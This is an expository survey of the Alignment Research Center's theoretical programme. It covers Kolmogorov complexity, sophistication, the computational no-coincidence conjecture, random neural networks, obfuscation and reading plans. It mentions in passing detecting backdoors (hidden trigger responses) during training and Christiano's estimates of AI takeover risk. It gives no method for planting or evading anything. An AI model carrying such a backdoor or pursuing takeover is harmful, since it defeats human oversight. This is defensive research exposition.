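For a neural network, the starting fact might be that harmful behaviour occurs less than once in a million runs. Hilton proposed a second method, which finds the best explanation of the model's overall training loss, then adjusts that explanation to focus on the inputs where the rare behaviour might occur. A reader compared the size of this adjustment to conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one object when given another.

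In 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to automate the search for an explanation by starting with a generic one that had many free parameters and using gradient descent to minimise its total surprise. ARC expected to do this while the model was training, so that the explanation could account for how training had shaped the model, including any backdoor (a hidden response to a secret trigger). Hilton said at the time that ARC was also considering other objectives for rare events. ARC now hopes to draw an estimator's advice from structure that it detects during training.

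## Defining an unexplained coincidence with Kolmogorov complexity

Surprise accounting requires someone to choose a reference class, but Kolmogorov complexity depends much less on such choices. The Kolmogorov complexity of a bit string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, because a program can begin with an interpreter for the other language. The constant is the same for every string, so it hardly matters for long ones, but it could easily exceed the 23 bits that explained Hilton's circuit.

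This suggests a definition of coincidence. A surprising pattern in a string has an explanation if the string has a description much shorter than itself. Otherwise, the pattern is an unexplained coincidence.

### Few strings have a short description

A program can contain the string it prints, so K(x) is never much more than the length of x. K(x) is also rarely much less than that length, because there are only 2^(n−c) − 1 programs shorter than n − c bits, and each prints at most one string. Fewer than one in 2^c n-bit strings can therefore have K below n − c. For example, fewer than one in 1,024 can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

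Vitányi (2006), in *Meaningful Information*, defines the randomness deficiency of x in a finite set S as

log₂|S| − K(x | S),

where |S| is the number of members and K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given S. Stating the position of x in a list of the members takes log₂|S| bits, so the deficiency is the number of bits that a better description saves. If it is close to zero, x is a typical member of S, with no simple property that sets it apart from most of the others.

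An unlikely property always produces a deficiency if a short program can test for it. Suppose a string x of 10,000 bits contains at most 4,000 ones. Only about one string in 2²⁹⁶ has so few, or about 2⁹⁷⁰⁴ strings in total. A program can list these strings in order and print the one at a given position. Stating the position takes 9,705 bits. If the rest of the program takes 100 bits, K(x) is at most 9,805, a saving of at least 195 bits. In general, a property with probability 2^−k saves about k bits, minus the length of the program that tests for it.

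In 1966, Per Martin-Löf defined randomness for infinite sequences using tests. A test is a program that, for every k, lists finite strings such that a sequence of coin flips has a probability of at most 2^−k of starting with one of them. A sequence fails the test if, for every k, it starts with a string listed for that k. It is Martin-Löf random if it fails no test. Equivalently, there is a constant c such that, for every n, the first n bits of the sequence have K of at least n − c, provided that K is defined with a prefix-free programming language, in which no program is the beginning of another.

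### Why the digits of π need a time limit

The proposed definition fails because no coincidence would count as unexplained under it. If a pattern is unlikely enough and a short program can test for it, the pattern gives the string a shorter description and so counts as its own explanation.

The digits of π show that plain Kolmogorov complexity also fails to distinguish chance patterns from those that need an explanation. The first million digits amount to about 3.32 million bits, but a very short program prints them. Six 9s in a row start at the 762nd decimal place. Random digits would contain such a run by that point about once in 1,460 times, so this is probably just chance. If every thousandth digit up to the millionth were a 7, which would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ in random digits, mathematicians would be certain that there was a reason. But the same short program would print the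 digits in both cases, so their complexity would be equally low.

This is the wrong answer because the program has nothing to do with either pattern. To learn about the 7s from it, we would have to run it and look at every thousandth digit, much like checking all 256 inputs to Hilton's circuit. An explanation should reveal the pattern with less work.

Time-bounded complexity, K^t(x), accounts for this work. It is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. Suppose t(n) steps are too few to calculate the digits of π, and no other short program prints them in time. The best program then has to contain nearly all 3.32 million bits. If every thousandth digit were a 7, the program could leave out those digits and save about 3,322 bits. Leaving out the six 9s would save 20 bits, but recording where the run starts would take about 10 of them.

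The result depends on the time limit. Known algorithms calculate n digits of π in time only slightly more than proportional to n, so a limit of n² steps would allow the short program again for large n.

### Sophistication and logical depth

A string of coin flips has high K and high K^t, although it contains nothing to explain. Sophistication measures only the structured part of a description. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) uses the version that Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow gave for finite strings. This version describes a string x with a program p and data d, where p prints x when given d. Together, p and d may be at most c bits longer than the shortest description of x. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest p that meets these conditions.

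For instance, Vitányi describes the string 1010…10 with a program p that takes the number 13 as its data and repeats "10" that many times. For coin flips, p just prints its data, so the sophistication is about 0. The definition also requires p to stop on all possible data. Vitányi shows that without this rule, p could always be a general-purpose interpreter with the real program in the data, and every string would have a sophistication of about 0.

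Charles Bennett's logical depth measures running time instead. In the simpler version that Antunes and colleagues use, the depth of x is the running time of the fastest program that prints x, among those at most c bits longer than the shortest.

Two strings are enough to tell all four measures apart. One is a typical string of n coin flips. The other is the first string of n bits that no program shorter than n bits prints within 2ⁿ steps. Such a string exists because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits. A program can find this second string by running each of those shorter programs for 2ⁿ steps, so it only has to contain n and some fixed instructions. *Useful Information* (Antunes, 2002) uses this kind of construction to show that strings with short descriptions can take exponential time to print.

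| String | K | K^t for t = 2ⁿ | Sophistication | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical coin flips | about n | about n | about 0 | time to copy n bits |
| First string with no short, fast program | about log n | at least n | at most about log n | more than 2ⁿ steps |

Sophistication and depth are more closely related than the second row suggests. Antunes and colleagues convert a running time into bits by taking the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long before stopping. A program of about log n bits can run for 2ⁿ steps, so on this scale the second string is not very deep. They prove that sophistication and depth measured this way always agree, up to logarithmic changes in both the values and c.

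However, they show that sophistication can depend heavily on c. For some strings, a small increase in c lowers sophistication by three quarters of the string's length. Bloem et al., in *Two Problems for Sophistication*, argue that many definitions of it are unsound and that measuring sophistication objectively may be impossible.

### What is uncomputable and what is probably hard

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could search for the first string with K above one million and print it. That program would be far shorter than one million bits, so the string's K would have to be below one million, which is a contradiction. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) notes that sophistication is uncomputable too.

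K^t can be computed by running every program of up to about n bits for t(n) steps, but this takes exponential time. Whether a much faster method exists depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert for random inputs. Digital signatures and secret-key encryption require them, and cryptographers generally believe that they exist, though nobody has proved it. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that for every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n, where ε > 0 is a constant, one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings once n is large.

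To show that hardness gives one-way functions, Liu and Pass use a function that takes a number ℓ and a string of bits. It runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t(n) steps, then returns ℓ and the program's output. Someone who could invert this function could find K^t(x) by trying each ℓ in turn until some program of that length prints x. So the function is hard to invert if K^t is hard to compute.

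The other direction uses a pseudorandom generator, which one can build from any one-way function. The generator stretches a random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. The seed and the generator together give a short, fast description of the output, so an efficient algorithm for K^t could tell it from coin flips. But an algorithm that occasionally errs might do so on exactly these outputs. Liu and Pass avoid this problem by constructing a generator whose outputs are spread over a large enough share of all strings.

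Guessing that K^t equals the string's length is nearly always close to correct. For 1,000-bit strings, the guess is within about 20 bits for all but about one in a million. Liu and Pass show that an efficient algorithm that did only slightly better than this guess would break one-way functions. The difficulty therefore comes from the rare strings that have structure, which are the ones that matter for coincidences. An estimator probably can't find every such structure, which is a reason to supply structure as advice.

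### How improbable a true sentence can be

Christiano and colleagues consider sentences instead of strings. They propose that an ideal estimator should give every true sentence φ a probability above ε·2^−|φ|, where |φ| is its length in bits and ε is a small constant. Misleading arguments may temporarily lower the probability, but further arguments should always be able to raise it above the bound. An unexplained coincidence would then be a true sentence for which some arguments push the probability below the bound and no further arguments can raise it back.

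Suppose there were only finitely many twin primes. This statement is short, but the heuristic argument gives it probability 0. The bound would require some further argument that the primes x and x + 2 are related in a way that leaves only finitely many such pairs.

A counting argument supports the bound. The sentences are written in a prefix-free code, meaning that no sentence is the beginning of another. The chance that a series of coin flips spells out φ is 2^−|φ|, and because the code is prefix-free, these chances add up to at most 1. If the estimator is well calibrated, sentences it assigns probability p are true about a fraction p of the time. The expected number of true sentences with probability below ε·2^−|φ| is therefore at most ε. With ε = 1/1,000, the chance that even one true sentence breaks the bound is at most one in a thousand.

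This is itself a heuristic argument, and Christiano and colleagues expect proving the bound for an interesting estimator to be difficult or impossible. An uninteresting estimator can satisfy it easily, for example by never giving an estimate below 2^−|φ| without a disproof.

Chaitin's Ω shows that the bound cannot be much higher. Ω is the probability that a prefix-free program eventually stops if coin flips determine its bits. Its first k bits determine which programs of up to k bits stop. Running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−(length) for each one that stops gives a total that rises toward Ω. Once the total reaches the number given by those k bits, any program of up to k bits that is still running will never stop, because it would push the total above Ω.

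Since no program can solve this problem for every k, no program can compute Ω. In fact, Ω is Martin-Löf random, and any computable method of guessing its first k bits succeeds with probability at most a constant times 2^−k. Exactly one of the 2^k sentences of the form "the first k bits of Ω are …" is true. No argument lets an estimator identify that sentence, so its probability stays near 2^−k, which corresponds to about k bits of surprise. The sentence is itself slightly more than k bits long, so its truth is not a coincidence in the sense above.

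For finite facts, the bound has the same weakness as plain complexity because it does not limit the length of the argument. If every thousandth digit of π up to the millionth were a 7, calculating the digits would prove the pattern and satisfy the bound. Excluding such explanations requires limiting either the argument's length, as surprise accounting does, or the time needed to check it, as the no-coincidence conjecture does for circuits.

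### Advice as a sequence of programs

In 2026 Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center proposed a form of advice that takes running time into account. His example is AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself, without any training data. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines every weight in the network. AlphaZero therefore has very low Kolmogorov complexity, like the digits of π, but running the short program means repeating the whole training run. A program that contains the weights themselves is fast, but it is as long as the network.

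Winer suggests that the advice might consist of a series of programs, starting with the short one, each longer and faster than the one before. Each would be a version of sophistication with a different time limit, so nobody would have to choose a single limit.

The proposal also draws on another definition of sophistication, as roughly the number of bits needed to specify a set in which the string is typical. *Sophistication as Randomness Deficiency* (Mota, Aaronson and colleagues, 2013) uses this definition. A trained network is very unusual among networks with random weights, but it may be typical of some other distribution that the advice describes. An estimator that works on average over that distribution could then handle the network. Winer describes this as turning worst-case problems into average-case ones.

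Finding such programs from the finished weights may be infeasible, because most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Winer describes this as a way to scramble an algorithm so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording structure as training adds it. Winer suspects that these records and the sequence of programs may be the same thing, but says ARC does not fully understand the connection. He calls many of the ideas about structure "half-baked" because ARC still lacks a fully understood, non-trivial example.

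## The no-coincidence conjecture

Advice about structure can correct an estimate only if that structure exists. The belief that it always does comes from Timothy Gowers's informal principle that any mathematical coincidence that looks outrageous has a reason behind it.

Gowers asked why mathematicians believe unproved statements, such as that π is normal, which roughly means that every digit appears equally often. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* considers what it would mean if 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits instead of 10. In a million random digits, an excess that large has a probability of about 10⁻²³⁶. The digit 3 actually appears 100,229 times in the first million decimal places of π, which is well within the range of chance. Gowers sees no sign of any reason for one digit of π to appear more often than the others, least of all a reason whose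 effects would not show in the first million digits. He infers that π is probably normal.

The reason for a coincidence need not be a proof, but it should make the pattern unsurprising. Gowers's principle differs from induction. If 3 made up 11 per cent of the first million digits, induction would suggest that the excess continues. Under Gowers's principle, the excess would have a reason, which might imply that the excess soon stops.

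### Chebyshev's bias

In 1853 the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes seem to leave remainder 3 on division by 4 more often than remainder 1. Up to one million, 39,322 primes leave remainder 3 and 39,175 leave remainder 1. Remainder 1 does not take the lead until 26,861. Yet in the long run each remainder accounts for half the primes, and nothing about divisibility by 4 obviously favours either.

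The reason involves the squares of primes. The formulas that govern these remainders count prime powers as well as primes, with each square counting as half a prime. In this weighted count, the two remainders should be equally common on average. But the square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1, so primes with remainder 3 should lead by about half the number of primes up to √x. For one million, this predicts a lead of 84. The actual lead is 147, and a difference of that size is an ordinary fluctuation. The Alignment Research Center cites the bias as an outrageous coincidence that turned out to have a heuristic explanation, although the only known proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

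### Truths that may have no proof

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five, and that this may be true for no deep reason. For example, 4,096 becomes 6,904, which is not a power of five. If the digits behave as if they were random, the expected number of exceptions with more than 100 digits is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The digits of large powers of two show no pattern from which to build a proof, so Dyson thought the statement was probably true but unprovable.

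The mathematician John Conway gave similar examples. In one, an even number m becomes 3m/2 and an odd number m becomes the whole number nearest to 3m/4. Starting from 8, this gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on. If even and odd numbers are equally common, the numbers grow by an average factor of √(3/2 × 3/4), or about 1.06, per step. The sequence should therefore never return to 8. Conway called such claims "probvious" and thought this one might have no proof.

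Neither example contradicts Gowers's principle, because a heuristic argument predicts the truth in both cases. An exception to Dyson's statement would be a coincidence.

A harder objection is that some arbitrary programs stop after exactly 100 steps, often with no explanation except that they do. ARC's researchers reply that a coincidence is outrageous only if it is too unlikely to expect given the number of candidates. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, about ten will occur by chance, without any further reason.

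### Soundness and consistency

Christiano and colleagues make the stronger conjecture that every true mathematical sentence has a deductive heuristic argument for its plausibility. The corresponding requirement for an estimator is soundness, which means that every true statement should remain plausible once the estimator has received all the arguments. The estimator only has to avoid ruling the statement out, not conclude that it is true.

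Like the lower bound on a true sentence's probability, this requirement is trivial to meet, for instance by returning 1/2 for every statement until someone proves or disproves it. The requirement is interesting only for an estimator that also presumes independence, and so risks giving a true statement a probability of almost zero.

Consistency statements are a difficult case. A set of axioms is consistent if no proof from them reaches a contradiction, which is a claim about infinitely many possible proofs. A simple estimator treats such a claim as a very long series of statements joined by "and", and Christiano and colleagues note that almost any claim of this kind then gets probability 0 by default. A sound estimator therefore needs an argument that raises the probability. Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency, so this argument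 cannot be a proof from the axioms themselves. Adding consistency as a new axiom only raises the same question about the larger set. Mathematicians trust the usual axioms partly because they think the axioms are true, but it is unclear how to turn that belief into an argument from presumed independence.

### The computational conjecture

ARC's formal version of Gowers's principle avoids infinite claims by considering only circuits. A circuit is reversible if every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so one can run the circuit backwards. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

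The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

To see why property P would be an outrageous coincidence, treat C as a random rearrangement of all the 3n-bit strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that ends in n zeros. About 2ⁿ of them should do so, and the probability that none does is

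(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

The Alignment Research Center suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly chosen bits and performs one of the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits. For n = 20, there are about 10^(56,000) such circuits, while e^(−2ⁿ) is about 10^(−455,000). Chance alone should therefore produce no circuit with property P among them.

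Some circuits do have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure of this kind, which a short advice string can describe.

### Why the statement takes this form

ARC's researchers first tried the principle on random graphs with three groups of n points and an edge probability of about 1/√n. Such a graph typically has about n^1.5 triangles. If it has far more than n^1.75 triangles, the edges between two of the groups must have an unusually strong pattern, and the advice can describe this pattern. The principle is true in this setting, but the researchers found this case too simple to be interesting.

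They then considered ordinary circuits with a single output bit, and took the coincidence to be that the output is always 1. This fails for two reasons. Deep random circuits often give the same output on every input, so a constant output is not surprising. A verifier also needs no advice, because it can run the circuit on a few random inputs.

The next version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. For a random function, only about one input in 2ⁿ gives all zeros, so sampling would take too long to find one. But random circuits of this kind still do not behave like random functions. Researchers believe deep random reversible circuits do behave like random permutations, so the final version uses them.

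Property P covers only the selected inputs because a reversible circuit produces every possible output exactly once, so across all inputs, one would always give an output that ends in n zeros. The total of 3n bits also matters. With 2n bits there would be only 2ⁿ selected inputs, each with a probability of 2⁻ⁿ of giving such an output, and P would hold by chance about 37 per cent of the time.

The conjecture would be trivially true if circuits were made only of Toffoli gates. The Toffoli gate, a standard reversible gate, flips its third bit only when the first two are both 1. A circuit made only of these gates therefore maps all zeros to all zeros, so it can never have property P.

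The 99 per cent figure allows the verifier to make mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible structure. Only 2ⁿ inputs now matter, so the chance of property P is again about 37 per cent. The verifier must accept every such circuit that has P, but it may have no way to tell which ones do. It can accept all circuits of this kind, whether or not they have P, because they are very rare among random circuits.

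The conjecture is slightly weaker than the idea behind it, because a verifier could satisfy it with advice that does not describe any structure. ARC's researchers accept that a clever use of sampling might make the conjecture trivially true, in which case they would revise it.

### NP and coNP

A question is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an efficient program can check, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. Whether a circuit has property P is a coNP question, because a single input can prove that the answer is "no". A certificate for "yes" would have to cover all 2²ⁿ selected inputs.

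The question is also as hard as any in coNP. Take an ordinary circuit D with n inputs and one output, and build a reversible circuit that acts on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. If D(x) = 1, the circuit leaves everything unchanged. Otherwise it flips every bit of z. Property P then holds exactly when D never outputs 1, and deciding that is a standard coNP-hard problem. (The footnote by the Alignment Research Center has this the wrong way round, with P true when D *can* output 1.)

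If the verifier had to reject *every* circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers, like most complexity theorists, think is false. They believe that requiring it to reject only 99 per cent of circuits makes a large difference, because the verifier then only has to detect that a circuit looks non-random in a way that might produce the property.

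The conjecture is hard to refute because a suitable verifier exists if NP = coNP. A refutation would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P and NP differ. The conjecture may also be impossible to prove. ARC suspects that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot rule out a circuit that has the property purely by chance.

The evidence so far is slight. ARC's researchers looked at small reversible circuits chosen at random from those with property P, and in each case it was obvious why the circuit had the property. They acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists expect the conjecture to be false.

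### Raising the 99 per cent

De Bona showed that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself. Suppose a verifier V wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the circuits without property P. Each wrongly accepted circuit has a short certificate, consisting of an input that shows the circuit lacks P and the advice with which V accepts it. Recognising such circuits is therefore an NP problem, and one can efficiently convert any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when V wrongly accepts C.

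The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C), each with its own advice. If C has property P, so does f(C), and the new verifier still accepts. If V wrongly accepts C, then f(C) also lacks P, and V may still reject f(C). If V rejects a fraction δ of these f(C), the error rate falls from 1 per cent to (1 − δ) per cent, and one can repeat the procedure.

The extra assumption is that some translation always gives a δ above a fixed positive number. V's guarantee does not ensure this, because it covers random circuits and f(C) is not random. The bound on the running time also rises quickly. With δ = 0.1, it takes 88 rounds to reduce the error rate to one in a million. If each translation squares the size of the circuit, the exponent in the bound grows by a factor of 2⁸⁸. De Bona is inclined to think the original conjecture is false.

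### Random neural networks that behave like random functions

ARC is more interested in neural networks than in reversible circuits. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) shows when a random network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs, as a random function would.

Let ρ be the correlation between a neuron's values for two different inputs, over the random choice of weights. Scale the weights so that each value has variance 1. In a very wide network, the correlation one layer later is

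f(ρ) = E[σ(X)σ(Y)] / E[σ(X)²],

where σ is the activation function and X and Y are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ. By the Hermite expansion, f(ρ) is a sum of powers of ρ with non-negative coefficients that add up to 1. So f(1) = 1, and f(0) is the square of the average of σ divided by the average of σ².

If σ has mean zero, then f(0) = 0. If σ is also nonlinear, the graph of f curves upward from 0 to 1, so it lies below the line f(ρ) = ρ. Each layer therefore shrinks a positive correlation, which is close to zero after many layers. If the mean is not zero, f(0) is positive, so even uncorrelated inputs produce correlated outputs.

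ReLU is never negative, so its mean on a standard normal input is positive, 1/√(2π) or about 0.399. As a result, one layer raises a correlation of 0 to 1/π, or about 0.32, and further layers push it towards 1. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU makes its mean zero, so a correlation of 0 stays at 0. Tanh already has mean zero and needs no such correction.

| Layers | Correlation with ReLU | Correlation with ReLU − 0.399 |
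|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

These figures are for the limit of infinite width. At width n, Dunbar and Aaronson can only show that the remaining dependence shrinks like 1/n, using an approximation that ignores still smaller terms. For random reversible circuits of polynomial size, the dependence is exponentially small.

Dunbar and Aaronson also propose a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. Here the coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of +1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. If the outputs are independent, each input gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so about 37 per cent of random networks have the property as printed. No verifier could accept all these networks and still reject 99 per cent of random ones. Using only half of the output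 numbers would fix this, because the probability would fall to about e^(−2^(n/2)). Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version is true.

### Obfuscated programs

Obfuscation is a natural test of the conjecture. Suppose someone takes a circuit that has property P for a simple reason and scrambles it so thoroughly that no efficient observer can see why. The scrambled circuit still has P, so if the conjecture is true, there must be advice for that circuit.

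Such advice exists and consists of the original circuit, the random choices used to scramble it, and a proof that the scrambling method preserves what a circuit computes. The verifier can repeat the scrambling and check that the result matches the scrambled circuit. Finding this advice from the scrambled circuit alone may be infeasible, but the conjecture only requires that it exist.

The same reasoning applies to any explicit counterexample. Suppose someone described a family of circuits and proved that they all have property P. That proof has a fixed length, so it could serve as advice for every circuit in the family. A refutation would have to show indirectly that every verifier fails on some circuit, without proving that any particular circuit has the property.

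ARC wants to record structure during training because developers need advice that they can find. Whoever scrambles a program already has the advice, and an algorithm that runs alongside training likewise has access to every change in the weights. But it needs that access from the start, and Matolcsi noted that a company might only be adding further training to an old model. He understood ARC's position to be that this could make the plan unworkable, and that the company might have to train a new model from scratch.

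### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the plan as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and the second is that finding these explanations for neural networks is tractable.

Christiano considers the first bet "very likely to be true". Simulated billiard balls, search algorithms and counts of primes often give surprising results, but in essentially every case people have eventually understood them well enough that their analysis roughly matches the results. He expects neural networks to differ from these only in their complexity.

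This record may be a biased sample, because mathematicians choose problems that they find interesting. One critic of the conjecture argues that most true statements are far more arbitrary. Matolcsi, who finds the principle dubious, suggests the Hadamard conjecture as a counterexample. It is the conjecture that for every m divisible by 4, there is an m × m grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. For m = 20, two random rows do this with probability 0.176, and there are 190 pairs of rows. If the pairs were independent, the expected number of such grids would be 2⁴⁰⁰ × 0.176¹⁹⁰, or about 10⁻²³. Yet such grids exist, and algebraic constructions explain this size and many others. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the Hadamard conjecture to be true, but Matolcsi reports that ARC could find no simple argument for it. ARC is therefore committed to the view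 that the Hadamard conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

Christiano puts the odds of the second bet at "less than 50-50". Mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex behaviour, and he hopes it could also find the explanations with a similar amount of compute. For this to work, the compute needed to explain a behaviour must not grow much faster with network size than the compute needed to find it. The failure so far to explain a 432-parameter network is evidence against ARC's current methods, but it does not show how the compute needed would grow with better ones.

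One reader of Christiano's post called the plan a bet on P = NP. The reply in the comments was that the plan might well fail but isn't really related to P = NP. If P = NP, one could efficiently find short advice for any circuit that has it, including an obfuscated one, but ARC only needs to find advice for networks whose training it can follow.

Another reader doubted that fully explaining a network would be enough for alignment, because whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on facts outside the network. ARC currently avoids this difficulty by considering only precisely defined questions. A third reader asked what would preserve the intended meaning of a property once it becomes part of a loss function. According to the reply, there is not yet a complete account of how to refer to things in the world that have no good definition.

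Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. In 2025 Matolcsi put the chance of success at roughly zero, and reported that his former colleagues usually said 10 to 20 per cent. He was nervous about giving so low a figure, but thought the stakes were so high that any higher figure would have obliged him to stay at ARC.

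## Learning the mathematics and joining the work

Two years of university mathematics should be enough to follow the main argument of most of these papers. Doing new work takes more, and how much depends on the problem.

### What everyone needs

All of this work uses probability, up to conditional expectation and jointly Gaussian variables, and linear algebra, for example to see why a covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ when the variables pass through a matrix W. Readers also need some complexity theory (circuits, polynomial time, NP), because an estimator has to be efficient, and fluency with asymptotics. An algorithm that takes time of order n/ε² is faster than one of order n²/ε² when the width n is large enough, but it may not be at width 16.

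Other subjects belong to one line of work each, and a newcomer can postpone all but one of them:

- cumulants and diagrams, for estimates about neural networks;
- spin glasses, the disordered magnets for which physicists developed the cavity method, for random formulas;
- additive combinatorics, for inverse theorems;
- algorithmic randomness, for definitions of structure;
- cryptography, for obfuscation and the hardness of finding structure.

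The mathematics required also varies within a single paper. Using the method of Wu and colleagues requires Gaussian integrals and matrix multiplication. Their full proofs also use Möbius inversion on set partitions, counting arguments from group theory, and a way of splitting symmetric tensors (arrays with several indices) into simpler parts.

The textbooks and test problems below are suggestions, and ARC does not prescribe them.

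| Paper or post | Know before page one | Learn on the way | Standard text | Test problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Formalizing the presumption of independence* | Expected values, covariance, proof writing | Prime heuristics, cumulants | Mitzenmacher and Upfal, *Probability and Computing* | Predict how many primes p below one million make 2p + 1 prime (worked below) |
| Wu and colleagues on wide random networks | Gaussians, matrices, what a neural network computes | Hermite polynomials, diagrams | O'Donnell, *Analysis of Boolean Functions* | Find Cov(X³, Y³) for standard Gaussians with correlation ρ (9ρ + 6ρ³) |
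| *Competing with sampling* and the paper on random products | Variance of an average, circuits | Half-spaces, permanents | Motwani and Raghavan, *Randomized Algorithms* | Find the mean and variance of the permanent of a random n × n matrix of ±1s (0 and n!) |
| *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* | Programming, how a transformer works | Importance sampling | Owen, *Monte Carlo Theory, Methods and Examples* | With 1,000 samples, estimate the chance that a standard Gaussian exceeds 5 (2.9 × 10⁻⁷; sampling around 5 gives a typical error of 8 per cent) |
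| *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations* | Conditional expectation, projections | Merging by regression, #P-hardness | Williams, *Probability with Martingales* | If a, b and c are uncorrelated, merge a + b, b + c and c + a to estimate a + b + c (weight 1/2 each, no error) |
| The post on surprise accounting | Logarithms, Boolean logic | Description length | Cover and Thomas, *Elements of Information Theory* | Is it worth 10 bits to raise the probability of each of 256 outputs from 25/32 to 31/32? (Yes, it saves 79) |
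| *A computational no-coincidence principle* | NP, coNP, reductions | Reversible circuits | Arora and Barak, *Computational Complexity* | Show that the conjecture holds if NP = coNP |
| *Survey propagation* | Conditional probability, graphs | The cavity method | Mézard and Montanari, *Information, Physics, and Computation* | Use messages to count the solutions of a chain of four variables with OR between neighbours (8) |
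| *Montréal Notes on Quadratic Fourier Analysis* | Finite fields, Fourier analysis on finite groups | Gowers norms | Tao and Vu, *Additive Combinatorics* | In lists of n bits, find how often x, y and x + y all lie in a set A (Σ Â(r)³) |
| Alignment Research Center, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* | What a Turing machine is | Sophistication, obfuscation | Li and Vitányi, *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* | Show that, for large n, an n-bit string with K(x) ≥ n has no run of √n zeros |

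The first problem reuses the method for twin primes. For each odd prime q, p must avoid remainder 0 and the one remainder that makes 2p + 1 divisible by q. This gives the same factor as for twin primes. The factor for 2 is also the same, because 2p + 1 is always odd. The constant is therefore again 1.3203, but the second number is near 2t instead of t, so the estimate is

1.3203 × ∫ dt/(ln t × ln 2t), from 2 to 1,000,000,

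or about 7,811. The true count is 7,746. Anyone who can find this estimate unaided is ready for the 2022 paper.

Misprints and changes of terminology can also confuse a careful reader. The 2022 paper misprints several formulas, so it is safer to test each one on a small case before using it. "Mean propagation" in that paper differs slightly from the method Wu and colleagues call by that name. They also warn that some authors divide Hermite coefficients by k!, and they borrow the term "quenched" from physics for an average over inputs with the weights fixed, as opposed to an "annealed" average over the weights.

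### Three reading orders

The times below are rough estimates for someone who studies ten hours a week.

| Background | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (3 weeks) | Textbook chapters on NP and circuits, then *A computational no-coincidence principle* (4 weeks) | Wu and colleagues, with the coding exercise below (4 weeks) | *Competing with sampling* and random products (3 weeks) |
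| Physics | Wu and colleagues, with the coding exercise (3 weeks) | *Competing with sampling* and random products (4 weeks) | *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (3 weeks) | Textbook chapters on NP and circuits, then *A computational no-coincidence principle* (5 weeks) |
| Computer science | *A computational no-coincidence principle* and *Competing with sampling* (2 weeks) | *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (3 weeks) | Gaussians, cumulants and Hermite polynomials from a textbook (4 weeks) | Wu and colleagues, with the coding exercise (4 weeks) |

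Each order starts with the most familiar material. Physicists usually know Wick's theorem and diagrams, so they can start with the neural networks. Computer scientists can start with the no-coincidence conjecture because it is a statement about circuits and certificates. Mathematicians can start with the number theory in the 2022 paper, since the complexity theory is more likely to be new to them.

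The coding exercise is to write the K = 1 and K = 2 versions of cumulant propagation. Wu and colleagues give pseudocode of fewer than 20 lines for each. If Y is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formulas for ReLU are

E[ReLU(Y)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

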